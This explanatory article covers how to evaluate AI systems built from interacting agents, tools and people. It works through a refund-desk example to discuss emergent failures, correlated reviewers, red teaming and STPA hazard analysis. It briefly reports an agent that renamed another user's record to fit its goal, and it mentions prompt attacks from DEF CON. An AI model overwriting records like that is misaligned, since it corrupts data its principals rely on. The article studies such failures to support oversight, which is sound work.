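# Evaluating AI systems made of interacting models, tools and people

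## Testing a model and testing the system around it

System-level evaluation tests an AI product as a whole, including the models inside it, the software they operate, the records they share, and the people who use and supervise it. In the more familiar kind of AI test, an evaluator gives one model a list of tasks and scores the answers. A product can fail even though each part of it passed its own tests, so a company that has tested every part separately may still know little about what happens when they run together.

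### Models, products and systems

A model is a neural network that has learned from data to turn an input into an output. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, only takes in text and produces text. To act on the world, it needs tools, which are programs it can call, such as a web search, a database query or a payment service. An agent is a language model with instructions and tools that runs in a loop, taking actions towards a goal. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 262 papers on how to validate such agents, describes a loop in which the agent takes in its situation, plans, calls a tool, reviews the result, updates its memory and starts again, sometimes passing part of the job to another agent.

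A system is its components, the links between them, and the setting they work in. A component can be a model, an agent, a tool, a store of records, or a person with a role in the system. Suppose an online shop has a refund desk where an intake agent reads customers' emails, a records agent looks up their orders, and a payments agent issues refunds of up to $500. A human supervisor approves larger refunds. All three agents might run on the same language model, but testing that model alone would not show whether the desk pays the right people.

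Published definitions of an AI system disagree about whether it includes people. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) defines a system as one or more models plus data inputs, hardware, software and interfaces. Scale, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers, defines a product as an application built on models, and a system as a product together with its users and surroundings. Its example of a system is a university student using an educational app that runs on a model like ChatGPT. The wider definition is more useful to an evaluator because people can cause failures that inspecting the software won't reveal, such as the supervisor at the refund desk approving everything that reaches her late on Friday afternoons.

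The distinction matters because safety at one level does not reliably carry over to the other. Scale compares giving a harmless language model access to a web browser or a payment system to mixing household cleaners that are safe separately but dangerous together. Conversely, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they add the right controls. Suppose someone can use a persuasive email to get the payments agent to issue a $5,000 refund. The agent should fail its own test, but the refund won't go through if the payment service rejects every transfer above $500 that lacks the supervisor's login.

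### What a benchmark takes for granted

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so its scores are comparable. A simple one consists of three-digit additions, and the score is the share that a model gets right. One model does all the work, anyone can check an answer against the rule, and the sums stay the same whatever the model writes.

Hardly any of this holds at the refund desk. Customers who dislike an answer write back, and their next email depends on the reply they received. Mirto and colleagues list five assumptions of simple component testing that agents break, and it is easy to see an equivalent of each at the desk.

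| Assumption | How it breaks at the refund desk |
|---|---|
| The same test gives the same result again | The intake agent summarises one email differently on two runs |
| Tests of the parts support claims about the whole | A correct summary leaves out the detail that the payments agent needed |
| Requirements fit into a list of inputs and correct outputs | The instructions include "escalate when appropriate" |
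| Testers can hold the conditions still | Customers argue, and orders change while the agents work |
| Testing before launch settles correctness | Stored notes pile up, and the shop revises its refund policy |

Integration tests, which run several parts together, are decades old, so a software engineer could fairly object that none of this is new. Mirto and colleagues concede this. They attribute the assumptions to a simplified, component-focused style of testing, and they regard the older methods as still necessary. But integration tests cover a limited set of interactions. Agents can send each other free text, whereas conventional programs exchange data in formats specified in advance, so nobody can list everything that might pass between agents.

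The scoring rule causes problems even in tests of a single model. In the SWE-bench benchmark, models repair bugs in real software projects, and a repair counts as a success if it passes the project's tests. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that passing the tests does not show whether a repair is secure. Some newer benchmarks place several agents in a simulated setting that reacts to them, which loosens the other assumptions, but they still need a rule for what counts as success.

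### Emergent failure

An emergent failure is one that appears when components run together but did not appear when they were tested separately. Suppose a customer of the refund desk returns two $400 items from the same order and mentions both in one email. The intake agent, which did well in tests for catching every request in a message, passes on two requests. The payments agent, which has never exceeded its limit, pays $400 twice. The shop wanted a person to review any customer's refund above $500, but this customer has received $800 without the supervisor knowing.

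*On Emergent Misbehavior*, by John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, describes two ways this can happen even when engineers have verified everything they thought of. In one, nobody thought to require a certain property, perhaps because it has no meaning for any single component. Collisions have no meaning for a brake on its own, nor does a customer's total for the payments agent, which handles requests one at a time.

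The other route to failure is an interaction that nobody considered. Suppose engineers show that components A and B running together guarantee property P, and that A and C together guarantee property Q. When all three run, P fails because C disturbs the interaction between A and B. For example, let A be the payments agent, B the supervisor and C the intake agent. When A and B run alone and receive whole requests, every refund above $500 reaches a person (P). When A and C run together, every item a customer mentions gets a decision (Q). When all three run, C splits requests, so some refunds above $500 no longer reach a person, even though each component behaves as its test required. The proof of P relied on the unwritten assumption that a claim arrives in one piece. Rushby gives this kind of interaction as the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes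 and engines.

This is an argument that such failures are possible, but it doesn't establish how common they are. Rushby's slides do list real cases from older technology, including the mid-air collision at Überlingen and an incident in which American planes shot down American helicopters over Iraq. For agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assembling them in the configuration that the operator will deploy and testing that configuration. Whether this is worth the extra effort for a given product depends on how often it finds problems that component tests missed.

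### Two other things called "emergent"

The word "emergent" already has a different meaning in AI research. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used "emergent abilities" for abilities that small language models lack and large ones have, and that nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from the small ones. Three-digit addition is a standard example. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

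Critics replied that part of the jump comes from the scoring. Giving credit only for a wholly correct sum hides partial progress, and a follow-up study found that some sudden improvements became gradual under more continuous measures. Other researchers doubt how far that result generalises. Krakauer and colleagues object more fundamentally to calling a jump in a score emergence. They say complexity scientists use the term when a new and much shorter description of a system becomes possible, whether or not the change is abrupt. For example, a physicist can describe a fluid by its pressure and volume instead of tracking its molecules.

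Researchers also use the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where a model given further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Like the abilities that come with size, this is a property of one model. A tester could find it by examining that model alone, but would never find the double refund that way.

### Is it only ignorance?

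An old objection to all talk of emergence is that the word merely records what we failed to work out about the parts. The philosophers Hempel and Oppenheim made this case in 1948, arguing that nobody can sensibly ask whether a property of a whole is emergent before settling three things.

Hempel and Oppenheim define emergence as relative to three choices. The first is what counts as a part. Adding up the volumes of a wall's bricks gives the volume of the wall, but adding up the volumes of its molecules does not. The second is which properties of the parts to include. If the properties of hydrogen include "forms a transparent liquid when combined with oxygen", then the transparency of water follows trivially, and nothing is ever emergent. If they include only the simplest properties, a great deal is emergent. For example, one cannot deduce the voltage of several connected batteries from their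 separate voltages alone, because it also depends on the wiring. The third choice is which theory to use for the deduction. A characteristic W of an object is emergent relative to a theory T, a part relation Pt and a class of attributes G if one cannot use T to deduce W from a description of the Pt-parts in terms of G. A later theory may make the deduction possible, and W is then no longer emergent relative to that theory. Rushby takes a similar view of system failures. He suspects that the word "emergent" is "more glitter than substance", and he traces the failures to ignorance of what we require, of how each component behaves, or of how the components interact.

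An evaluator can accept this account. In a test report, Hempel and Oppenheim's parts are the components, the attributes are whatever the component tests measured, and the theory is the rule for combining those results into a forecast for the whole system. The double refund is emergent relative to the tests the shop ran. If the shop adds a test that counts how many requests the intake agent makes out of one order, and a rule that adds up the payments, the failure becomes predictable and is no longer emergent, which is progress. Some philosophers defend a stronger kind of emergence, in which wholes gain basic causal powers that their parts lack, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* explains, but the double refund can be explained without it.

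A drawback of the relative definition is that it makes "emergent" depend on how good the component tests were, so a careless tester will find many emergent failures. A claim to have found one means little without a list of the component tests that were run.

### Errors that multiply

Some failures of long tasks look mysterious and are only arithmetic. Suppose a complicated refund takes fifty steps and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, meaning that a failure at one makes failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all fifty succeed is

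0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 = 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605.

Errors compound, so four runs in ten go wrong somewhere although every component has an excellent score. Compounding can do a lot of damage, but anyone with the component scores could have predicted it. John Stuart Mill drew a similar line in the nineteenth century between causes whose joint effect is the sum of their separate effects, as with mechanical forces, and causes whose joint effect is not, as when an acid and a base make salt and water. Later writers called additive effects "resultant". Hempel and Oppenheim insist that the rule of combination is an empirical matter even for these effects. People had to find out that weights add up, for example.

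The fifty steps often don't fail independently. One garbled order number, for example, may cause ten steps to fail in the same run. If all fifty steps run every time and each still fails 1% of the time, the component scores alone put the success rate anywhere between 50% and 99%. It is 99% if the failures always occur in the same runs, and 50% if no two failures ever share a run, because they then spoil 50 × 1% = 50% of runs. Independent failures would give about 60%. A measured rate of 75% is therefore consistent with the component scores. A rate of 30%, over enough runs to rule out bad luck, points to a problem, because the steps are doing worse together than they did in their own tests.

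The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. With a 99.9% success rate at each step, the forecast that assumes independent steps rises to about 95%. Making the steps more reliable would not have prevented the double refund, because every step succeeded and the money still went out without anyone noticing.

### Red teaming, from war games to chatbots

Red teaming is a structured exercise in which a team looks for ways a plan or system could fail or be made to fail. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s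 by having independent evaluators attack classified systems to find the weaknesses first. Companies hired "tiger teams" for similar work in the 1990s. After the attacks of September 2001, the practice broadened, and security red teams now also try to get through locked doors and telephone staff under false names.

AI developers borrowed the term "red teaming" from security and dropped much of its meaning. In August 2023, at the hacker conference DEF CON, thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models, mostly by typing prompts meant to make them misbehave, such as by revealing a (fake) credit card number. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, remarked at the time that this is closer to stress-testing software than to what a security red team does. By 2024, researchers commonly used the term in this narrower sense. In *STAR* (2024), a paper on red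 teaming language models, attackers supply prompts and annotators judge whether the responses count as safety failures.

There were decent reasons for this. Testing with prompts needs no special access, so anybody can take part. Testers have little time, and CSET (2025), reporting on its workshop with testers from government, industry and universities, considers it understandable that most exercises stick to a single model. A flaw in a widely used model may also turn up in every product built on it. But the AI and security communities had also grown separate. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on security red teaming. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, while none of the security papers did. None of the AI papers reported the opening stages of a security exercise, such as agreeing the terms of the engagement or scanning the target.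 The review covers only what people wrote up, and they may have done more. Microsoft's testers, for example, describe work with whole products in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025).

CSET gives the example of an app that passes data between a language model and outside services such as a search engine. Attacking the model alone will not expose a weakness in that traffic, and a real attacker has no reason to target only the model. Majumdar and colleagues also criticize testing only the model, and propose a framework that covers the whole life cycle of a system as well as the model inside it.

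### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful because they compare models on the same tasks under the same rules. The developer can rerun a benchmark after every update, and since a program usually does the scoring, a thousand runs need not take much more human effort than ten. Red teaming can never prove that a system has no weaknesses, only that it has some, and the result depends heavily on who takes part. CSET would like testers to be able to judge whether one system had a better red-teaming exercise than another, but treats this as a goal still to be met.

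Testing a component many times can reveal small differences in reliability that have large effects on the whole system. If a run requires fifty independent steps, about 60% of runs succeed when each step is 99% reliable, but only about 36% succeed when each is 98% reliable. A handful of clever attackers will not notice a gap of one percentage point. A thousand automatic trials of a step would produce around ten failures at 99% and twenty at 98%, which is usually enough to tell them apart. Evaluators can also use component scores this precise to predict how the whole system will perform. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends comparing what the component benchmarks predict with what the assembled system does, to estimate how much of the result comes from the assembly.

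## Mapping the parts of the system and how they affect each other

To find failures that arise between components, an evaluator first needs a map of the system. The map has a box for every component and an arrow wherever one component can change what another does. Each arrow is labeled with what passes along it, such as an email, an order record or an approval. An ordinary software diagram is a good start, but it may leave out the people, the stored notes and anything that two components share.

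In the map of the refund desk, an arrow leads from the customer to the intake agent, which turns each email into one or more refund requests. The arrows continue to the records agent and then to the payments agent. From there, one arrow goes to the payment service and another, for requests above $500, goes to the supervisor's queue. Every agent writes notes in a case file that the others can read. The customer gets a reply and possibly a refund, and may write again. If all three agents run on one language model, the model gets its own box, with an arrow to each agent.

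### Where the system ends

*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a September review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, defines such a system by its participants instead of its models. The system must have at least two participants that others can address separately and whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared records, joint decisions or delegated actions. The refund desk therefore has three agents although it has only one model. If the payments agent drafts a decision, criticises the draft and corrects it before sending anything out, those steps all stay inside one box.

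There is less agreement about what to include besides the agents. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) puts the person who sets the task inside the system and treats everything else, including computers, other people and other agents, as its environment. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers only agents that a single organisation configures and deploys.

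A boundary around the three agents alone would be too narrow for the refund desk, because it leaves out the supervisor's Friday afternoons and the customer's second email. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to ask, while a system is still being designed, how people might game it or come to rely on it too much. Answering that requires a map that includes people. But the shop could also draw the boundary too wide by adding the bank, the courier and the online forums where customers swap advice. All of these affect refunds, but the shop can't run the bank in a test, and a map that connects everything to everything wouldn't help testers decide where to look.

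A workable compromise is to put inside the boundary whatever the tester can run, imitate or change, and to replace the rest with an input and a written assumption, such as "Customers send one claim at a time." The shop's test still misses how the excluded parts would react, but someone can check the assumption later.

### A $900 refund that nobody reviews

Suppose the double refund happens again with a larger claim. A customer asks for a $900 refund for a broken camera and lens from the same order, and the intake agent splits the claim into two $450 items.

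| Component | What it does with the claim | What its own test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Turns the email into two requests for $450 | Every item in the email appears in a request, with the right amount |
| Records agent | Finds the order and confirms both prices | The details match the database |
| Payments agent | Pays $450, then pays $450 again | No request above $500 gets paid without approval |
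| Supervisor | Receives nothing | She decides correctly on the cases that reach her |

All four still pass, but the reason for the failure is fairly easy to find on the map. The $500 rule sits on the arrow from the payments agent to the supervisor, but the number the rule depends on comes from the intake agent, two steps earlier. In effect, the intake agent determines which claims a person reviews, although nobody gave it that job and no test covers it. If it can turn one claim into *n* requests, the payments agent's real limit is *n* × $500 per claim, so ten requests can pay out $5,000.

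The same check works on other systems. For every limit, approval or alarm on the map, the evaluator finds the component that produces the value the control depends on, and asks whether anyone has tested how that component affects the control.

The failure also involves two levels of organisation, because the shop's policy applies to claims and a claim can contain several requests. The next levels up are the customer, who may make several claims in a month, and the shop's total spending on refunds. A rule that works at one level may have no effect at the next, so the evaluator should note the level at which each rule applies.

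### Loops inside and around an agent

The $900 claim passes through the desk once, from left to right, but many effects loop back to where they started. Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research connect the loop inside each agent to three outer loops, with influence running in both directions.

One outer loop runs between the agent and a person, who sets the task, answers questions and approves some actions. People can't spell out in advance what is safe in every situation, so Miehling and colleagues suggest deciding beforehand who controls which decisions. Agents could make routine decisions with limited risk and leave novel or irreversible ones to people. But a long run of low-risk automatic decisions may add up to a large risk, as when a hundred unreviewed refunds of $450 come to $45,000. Miehling and colleagues acknowledge this problem but leave open how to detect it.

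Another loop runs between agents. When one agent hands part of a task to another, it sets the other's goal, and with each handoff the person's original instruction constrains that goal less. At the refund desk, "sort out this customer's complaint" becomes "two items, $450 each" and then "pay $450", which no longer mentions the complaint.

The third outer loop connects the agent to its environment through tools, which it uses to act and to get information. Miehling and colleagues cite an experiment in a simulated workplace where an agent could not find the user it needed, so it renamed another user to match, changing the record it was relying on. A map with a single arrow from the staff directory to the agent would not show this possibility, so it helps to check whether the agent can also write to each source of information.

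The paper's larger claim is that these loops can give a system abilities that its agents lack. Miehling and colleagues measure agency by three capacities: acting towards a goal, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relation changes. A thermostat has only a simple form of the first. They argue that a group of fairly simple agents could have more agency by this measure than any of its members, and might even acquire causal reasoning. They base this largely on research in infant development and neuroscience, and they say that such abilities would not appear automatically. An evaluator can use the loops without accepting this claim.

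### Diagrams for feedback and levels

Diagrams made of boxes and plain arrows soon become ambiguous. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) proposes a notation called Agentology, which has two kinds of diagram. One of them, the structure diagram, shows which parts of the system are connected. It has separate symbols for deterministic programs, probabilistic agents, humans, the system's triggers and its effects. Different lines mark one-way information, two-way communication, and coordination through a change in the surroundings. The last is easy to overlook. For example, two agents at the refund desk may never exchange a message but still influence each other because both edit the case file.

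A process diagram shows the order of events. Each box is a stage, a solid arrow leads to the next stage, and a dashed arrow marks feedback, where a later stage changes an earlier one. Small-scale processes go at the bottom and their large-scale results at the top. For the refund desk, the bottom row might contain the boxes "customer lists items separately", "intake agent makes several small requests" and "money arrives the same day". A solid arrow leads up from this row to "customers tell each other that itemised claims get paid faster", and a dashed arrow leads from there back down to the first box.

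This feedback is reinforcing, since each round brings more itemised claims. A weekly budget check that tightened the limit whenever refunds surged would be inhibiting. Drawing on an earlier classification by Fromm, Darius and colleagues write that a mixture of the two kinds can settle into balance, while either kind alone tends to make a system unstable. Their example is language models trained on web pages that contain text from earlier models. If people correct errors in that text before it is used for training, the quality of the web may hold up, but otherwise the errors may accumulate with each round.

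Darius and colleagues also call feedback a necessary but not sufficient condition for emergence. This is hard to reconcile with Fromm's simplest type, which has no feedback from the whole to its parts and includes unintended faults. The $900 refund needs no feedback either, so an evaluator who searched the map only for loops would miss it. The examples show that the notation can describe such failures, but they don't show whether people who use it find more of them.

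### Coupling and Perrow's argument

Coupling is how quickly and directly a change in one component affects another. The organisational theorist Charles Perrow made it central to a theory of accidents after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to the encyclopaedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, four things failed there, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them separately. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training.

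Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, argued that accidents like the one at Three Mile Island are bound to happen in some systems. Parts of any system will sometimes fail. In an interactively complex system, several small failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand at the time. If the system is also tightly coupled, the effects spread before anyone understands what is happening. Training and backup equipment help, but Perrow thought they could not keep up with the complexity. He called the result a "normal accident" because it arises from the nature of the system.

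Complexity and tight coupling don't always go together. Features that make a system complex include feedback loops, indirect information and parts that share a common cause of failure. A tightly coupled system has little slack, and its steps must happen in a fixed order and without delay. In the encyclopaedia entry, a dam is simple but tightly coupled, so when part of it fails, people understand what has happened but may be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can replace an absent teacher and a dean can withdraw a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, while an assembly line is neither.

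The refund desk has several of the complex features. The agents share a model and a case file, and the payments agent gets the customer's claim only through requests that another agent wrote. Coupling varies from one arrow to the next. A request can wait all weekend in the supervisor's queue, but a payment may leave within seconds and be hard to recover. Holding each payment for an hour would loosen the coupling there and give somebody time to notice a second payment.

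Andrew Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents and defines its concepts badly. The encyclopaedia entry supports much of his first objection, stating that simple component failures cause far more accidents and that Bhopal, Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not true system accidents.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that complexity and coupling raise the risk of accidents but deny that accidents are inevitable. They say Perrow was right that backups can backfire, but that he considered no other engineering remedy. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its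 coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors, limit the handovers between them, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake.

Dulac and colleagues also point out that accidents can happen when no component has failed, which is the starting point of Leveson's own accident model. This may be the more important objection for AI systems, because the accidents Perrow describes start with failures, and no component failed in the case of the $900 refund.

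His warning about safeguards applies to the repair too. Suppose the shop adds a running total for each order to the case file and tells the payments agent to stop at $500. If the two $450 requests arrive together and the shop processes them in parallel, the total can still be zero at both checks because neither payment has updated it yet, and $900 goes out again. The shop can prevent this by making the second request wait for the first, but then one stuck request holds up all the others for that order. The repair is probably worth making, but it adds arrows to the map that need their own tests.

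Loosening a system also has a drawback, because warnings pass less easily between loosely coupled parts. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back the emergency cooling when they should have left it on. The plant was running at about 9% of capacity and escaped damage. An engineer at the company that built the reactor wrote a memo urging the company to warn other plants, but the memo was still passing between departments when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake. At the refund desk, a supervisor who spots a split claim on Friday needs a quick way to tell whoever maintains the intake agent.

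### Shared causes and the value of a second opinion

The box for the shared language model matters most when the shop relies on one agent to catch another's mistakes. Suppose the shop adds two reviewing agents, and each misses 10% of wrong refunds. If their misses are independent, only 1% of wrong refunds get past both. If both reviewers run on the same model, they are likely to miss many of the same cases.

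The correlation ρ measures how far their misses coincide. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two reviewers always miss the same cases. Let *p* be each reviewer's miss rate. Let X be 1 when the first reviewer misses an error and 0 when it does not, and let Y do the same for the second. Both X and Y have average *p* and variance *p*(1 − *p*). Both reviewers miss exactly when XY = 1, so the chance of that is the average of XY. This average equals the product of the two separate averages, *p*², plus the covariance of X and Y, which is ρ times the variance:

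P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

With *p* = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. Out of 10,000 wrong refunds, one reviewer would let 1,000 through, two independent reviewers 100, and the correlated pair 550. The second reviewer still helps, but much less than if the two were independent. The shop would do better with two worse reviewers that each missed 20% independently, since together they would let only 400 through.

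Adding more reviewers of the same kind may not help much. Their misses could have a correlation of 0.5 if the model can't detect about 5.3% of errors and each reviewer misses 5% of the rest at random. A third reviewer would then cut the joint miss rate from 5.5% to about 5.3%, and adding more would barely lower it further.

Reid and colleagues call this "monoculture collapse". In their invented example, five fraud-detection agents built on one base model all overlook a new scheme, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. Buying models from different companies may reduce the problem but not remove it, since the models are often trained on overlapping data. The shop can measure the problem by giving both reviewers the same 200 planted errors and counting how many both miss. It should expect about two if the reviewers' misses are independent and about eleven if the correlation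 is 0.5.

Agreement can also mislead because the reviewers influence each other, a problem Reid and colleagues treat separately as "conformity bias". On the map, monoculture is a box with arrows to both reviewers, and conformity is an arrow from one reviewer to the other. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the second should reduce conformity, but it would not fix a blind spot that both inherited from the same model.

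### Other failures to look for on the map

Reid and colleagues list four more ways in which agents under one organisation's control can fail together. One is a cascading reliability failure, in which one agent's error becomes the next agent's input. In their example, a forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. Although the later agents work correctly, the purchasing agent buys materials for 105,000 units, and the production and shipping agents plan for the same number.

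Communication can fail even when a message is accurate, because the message can still mislead its recipient. For example, one agent reports that an electrical substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. Another agent thinks this means the power is back and tells the public, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. At the refund desk, the message "Two items, $450 each" is also accurate, but it could mislead because it omits that both items belong to a single $900 claim.

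Sometimes a system fails because two components that should be linked are not. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that orders games consoles to meet demand from a sudden fashion while a pricing agent raises the price by 250%, so the consoles arrive just as customers stop buying. Neither agent took the other's likely response into account, which Reid and colleagues call a "deficient theory of mind". An evaluator can look for this problem by finding two components that affect the same thing, in this case sales, but have no link between them.

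The remaining mode is "mixed motive dynamics", where agents have conflicting goals. For example, one agent tries to keep products in stock while another tries to avoid tying up cash in unsold goods. The second agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, and the first responds by splitting its orders into purchases of $9,999.

That looks almost identical to the $900 refund, but the maps differ. The stock agent splits its orders because of the approval rule, which creates a feedback loop between the two agents, and a stricter rule might only produce smaller orders. The intake agent splits the claim because it is instructed to list every item. Its goals don't reward avoiding review, so adding up the requests should work as long as the total stays up to date. An evaluator who saw only the payment records could not tell these cases apart.

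All of these examples are invented, so they show how such failures could happen but give little evidence of how often they do. Reid and colleagues present the list as a foundation, not a complete catalogue. They also match the failure modes to common arrangements of agents. Only cascading failures apply to a single agent, while all six modes apply to a network of agents that different departments run.

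### A checklist for the finished map

The review by Yang and colleagues uses eight "configuration dimensions" to describe how a system is arranged. Evaluators can check their map for gaps by using each dimension as a question about it.

| Dimension | Question | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Communication topology | Who can contact whom directly? | Requests move along a chain from intake to payments |
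| Protocol semantics | What does a message preserve about its origin and purpose? | A request gives an item and an amount, with no link to the rest of the claim |
| Principal composition | Who takes part, and how independent are they? | Three agents on one model, and one person |
| Coordination mechanism | How do separate contributions become one decision? | Each agent finishes its step and hands over |
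| State architecture | What do components store, who can change it, and how long does it last? | Every agent can edit the case file |
| Membership and trust | Who may join, and whom do the others trust? | The set of agents is fixed, but anybody can send an email |
| Authority placement | Who holds powers or can pass them on? | The payments agent can spend $500 per request, and the intake agent controls the number of requests |
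| Oversight architecture | Who can watch, and how much can they see? | The supervisor sees only requests above $500 |

Yang and colleagues also name six "interaction interfaces", which are the points in a run where information, power or a decision passes from one place to another. The evaluator fills in the dimensions once for each version of the system, and goes through the interfaces again for each scenario. The $900 claim looks like this:

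| Interface | What to trace | The $900 claim |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | What enters the system | One email about two broken items |
| Message transfer | What one participant passes to another | Two requests for $450 |
| State propagation | What somebody stores now and somebody else reads later | Two separate entries in the case file |
| Authority transfer and action | Where a message leads to the use of a power | Two payments, each within the limit |
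| Collective commitment | Where several outputs become one decision | No step decides on the claim as a whole |
| Detection and intervention | Who can notice a problem, and whether there is time to act | The supervisor's queue stays empty |

The checklist comes from research on attacks but also works for accidents, as the claim illustrates. It has no dimension for speed. Timing comes up mainly under detection and intervention, where Yang and colleagues note that prevention has to come before the harm is irreversible. So an evaluator should also label each arrow with how long an effect takes to travel along it and whether anyone can reverse the effect.

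The dimensions often change together. If the shop lets the supervisor see whole claims, the oversight changes, but the shop probably also has to change what each request contains and what the case file stores. Yang and colleagues advise changing one dimension at a time when comparing two versions of a system, and reporting which dimensions changed together when that is impossible. They also warn against assuming that interaction always makes a system less secure. The records agent, for example, may catch a price that the intake agent copied wrongly. The map should include arrows showing where components correct each other, or the shop may remove one of these checks to simplify the system.

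## Finding hazards before any test is run

A map shows where effects can travel, but even a small system has more routes than anyone can test. Hazard analysis narrows down which routes to test. Before running anything, the analyst lists the outcomes the owners could not accept and works out how the system might produce them.

### Broken parts and missing control

Engineers have long used two methods to find hazards before testing. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists the ways each component can fail and traces the consequences. A fault tree starts with an accident and works back to the combinations of failures that would cause it, which lets the analyst calculate the accident's probability. Suppose the payments agent ignores its limit on 1 in 100 requests above $500, and the payment service fails to block 1 in 1,000 improper transfers. If these failures are independent,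 the desk pays 1 in 100,000 requests above $500 without approval.

The sum is right, but it leaves out the $900 claim that the intake agent split in two. No component failed in that case, so the sum had no entry for it. An analyst who already knew about split claims could add a branch for them, but a method that starts from failures gives other analysts no reason to look for them.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, proposed a different model of accidents, known as STAMP, in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). In STAMP, safety is a property of the whole system, which stays safe as long as something keeps its parts, and their effects on one another, within certain limits. A broken part can cause that control to fail, and so can a rule that doesn't fit the situation. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) therefore treats safety as a control problem, not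 only a failure problem, and describes the assumptions behind fault trees as incomplete.

A landing accident at Warsaw in September 1993 shows the difference. The software of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 prevented the pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, where it would be very dangerous. It determined whether the plane had landed partly by checking whether each main landing-gear strut carried at least 6.3 tons. The plane touched down on one side first because of a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. According to Thomas (2018), the reversers were unavailable for nine seconds and the wheel brakes for four, although the software worked as its designers intended. Two people died. Airbus later lowered the threshold to 2 tons.

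The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) lists the conditions that must hold before an analyst can study parts separately and add up the results. The parts must work independently and behave the same alone as they do together. There must be no feedback loops or other indirect effects, and examining interactions between two parts at a time must be enough. Simple electromechanical equipment came close to meeting these conditions. The refund desk doesn't, because its agents share a case file and customers write back.

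The handbook also claims that in every comparison, Leveson and Thomas's method found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more, at a much lower cost. This claim comes from the method's developers, who refer readers to presentations at MIT's workshops on the method for details. The argument about split claims and landing gear doesn't depend on this claim.

### Losses and hazards

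That method is STPA, short for Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, and it has four steps. The analyst begins with losses, meaning things that the people involved value and would not accept losing. The shop's owner might name money that goes to people who weren't owed it, and customers who never get the money they are owed. A hazard is a condition of the system that leads to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. The refund desk has at least three:

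- H1: The desk pays a refund that the shop does not owe.
- H2: The desk pays more than $500 on one order without a person's approval.
- H3: The desk leaves a valid claim unpaid.

H2 may cost the shop nothing if the customer is honest and the camera really is broken. It is still a hazard because a dishonest customer would turn it into a loss, and the shop can't choose its customers.

A hazard has to be something the system's owners can act on, so "customers lie" doesn't belong on the list. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) gives the example of a builder repairing a roof, who can put a fence round that roof but not round the neighbour's.

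Every later step depends on these choices. An owner who thinks only about money will list only H1 and H2, and by that standard a desk that never pays anyone would count as the safest.

### The control structure

Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. A controller is anything that gives commands, such as a person, a program, an agent or a whole organisation. The controllers with the most authority go at the top, with commands running down the page and feedback about the results running back up. An evaluator who already has a map can start by keeping only the arrows that carry commands or feedback.

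At the refund desk, the owner sets the $500 limit, the supervisor approves or rejects large refunds, and the payments agent sends payment instructions to the payment service. In return, the payment service confirms each transfer, the supervisor's queue shows her which refunds are waiting, and the owner may get a monthly total.

Each controller also has a process model, its picture of what it controls. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, notes that accidents often occur when this picture is wrong. At Warsaw, the software's process model showed the aeroplane still in the air. The payments agent has an accurate view of a $450 request but treats it as the whole claim, and the supervisor believes that every large refund reaches her. Neither picture gets corrected, because the diagram has no feedback arrow to the payments agent for what has already been paid out on the order,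 and none to the supervisor for payments that bypassed her queue.

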